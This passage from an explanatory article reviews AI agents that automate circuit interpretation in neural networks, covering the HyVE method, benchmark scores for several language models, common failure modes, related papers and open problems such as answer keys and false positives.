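2. Hypothesise: state in a sentence or two what the component does.
3. Validate: plan an intervention, predict its result, run it, and decide whether the hypothesis survives.

If the hypothesis fails, HyVE tries another, up to a limit of three. At the end, it gives each component one of five role labels and a short description, and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

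One network outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE found that the first MLP's output differs between "x" and other tokens, and hypothesized that the MLP detects "x". Its proposed test was to patch the MLP's activations from "x" tokens into other tokens, and vice versa. If the hypothesis is right, the fractions should change as if the tokens themselves had changed.

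Khan and colleagues tried HyVE with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored all the written answers, including their own, and the lower of the two scores counted for each answer.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
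| Right description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always choosing "mapper", the most common label, would be right for 72 of the 163 components, so the baseline for the label scores is 44%. The written descriptions are a harder test. The best model averages only 0.59, with half marks given for partly right answers.

The task scores are weak evidence of whether the agent understood the mechanism, because the agent sees examples of the network's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed steps. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same language model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the network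 in the other four.

### Where the agents go wrong

Khan and colleagues rated each stage by hand for 17 components. The hypotheses from the three strongest models nearly always followed from the observations, but many of the planned tests were incomplete. In a network that flags spam words, HyVE with one of the models generated the hypothesis that an MLP combines information from earlier tokens to detect spam patterns at particular positions. The planned test could show that the MLP matters for spam, but not whether it combines information from earlier tokens.

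GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but designed weaker tests. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as wrong array shapes or off-by-one indexing.

Validation helped when it worked. Without it, the share of tasks that HyVE described correctly fell from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 83% to 69% with Gemini, but only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. So validation improved the final answers of at least two models on these circuits, which Haklay and colleagues hadn't found on the published ones. Most of each model's score still came from its first guess.

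Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, which adds three numbers. Researchers had published the circuit after the reported training cut-offs of the language models, which makes memorisation less likely. It has ten components, including some that seem to contain the answer but have little effect when patched. Khan and colleagues worked out the reference roles with their own interventions, and three people rated the agent's descriptions:

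| Language model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but here it often described components as causal when they only correlated with the answer. Researchers make the same mistake when they infer a causal role from a probe without intervening. The test covered only one circuit, so the ranking could easily change on another, but the result shows that success on small synthetic networks doesn't guarantee success on a real one.

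### Finding the circuit as well

Both agents were given the circuit. In practice, researchers first have to find it, and a discovery algorithm may miss components or include irrelevant ones. An agent that trusts the algorithm's output could invent roles for the irrelevant components. Neither study measures how often this would happen, so their scores don't show how well an agent would do if the circuit also had to be found.

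*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) covers more of the process than earlier work by using agents both to find features and to explain them. One agent writes sets of prompts and looks for features that separate them and seem to belong together. Another proposes competing explanations and tests them on new prompts. The paper reports better explanations than a language model gives in one attempt. However, the method finds single features rather than circuits, and a feature can separate two sets of prompts without affecting the output.

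*S^3martCirc* (2026) comes closer to automating the whole process. It argues that finding a circuit and explaining it depend on each other, and proposes a self-supervised method that does both together. It reports recovering known circuits whose interpretations people have already validated. This is encouraging, but Haklay and colleagues warn against relying on such evidence because the published explanations may be incomplete.

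### What better language models would fix

Several of these failures should become rarer as language models improve. Better models would make fewer array errors and detect when a test ignores half of the hypothesis. Dividing the work between models might already help, since GPT-5.4 planned the best tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code most reliably. The scores are for models from 2025 and early 2026 and will soon be out of date.

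Another problem is the lack of an agreed answer key. An agent that understood a circuit better than the people who published it would score lower wherever it disagreed with them. Training a network to contain a known mechanism provides a reliable key, but only for that network. Memorisation may also get worse, because newer models will have been trained on more of the literature. Testing them on newly published circuits avoids memorisation for a while, but the scoring still relies on one team's explanation.

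More capable agents also can't choose between explanations that fit all the evidence equally well. In the network that decides whether exactly one of two inputs is true, an agent could find both of the smallest circuits and describe each correctly, but which one it should prefer would still depend on what the explanation is for. The method of Saulus and colleagues produces a single answer, but only by assuming anchors and a known number of factors.

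An agent can test hundreds of hypotheses in a day, so it also has more chances to accept a wrong one than a researcher testing by hand. Suppose that a wrong hypothesis passes a weak test 10% of the time. If an agent makes three independent attempts, as HyVE's limit allows, the chance that at least one wrong hypothesis passes is 27%. With 20 attempts, it is 88%. Stricter tests would lower these chances, and so would a final check on data the agent hadn't used to choose its hypothesis.

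Someone also has to decide what to explain. Haklay and colleagues chose the behaviours and supplied the prompts, and Khan and colleagues supplied five labels for the roles. An agent could make these choices itself, but the resulting circuit would depend on the agent's prompts just as much as it would on a person's.
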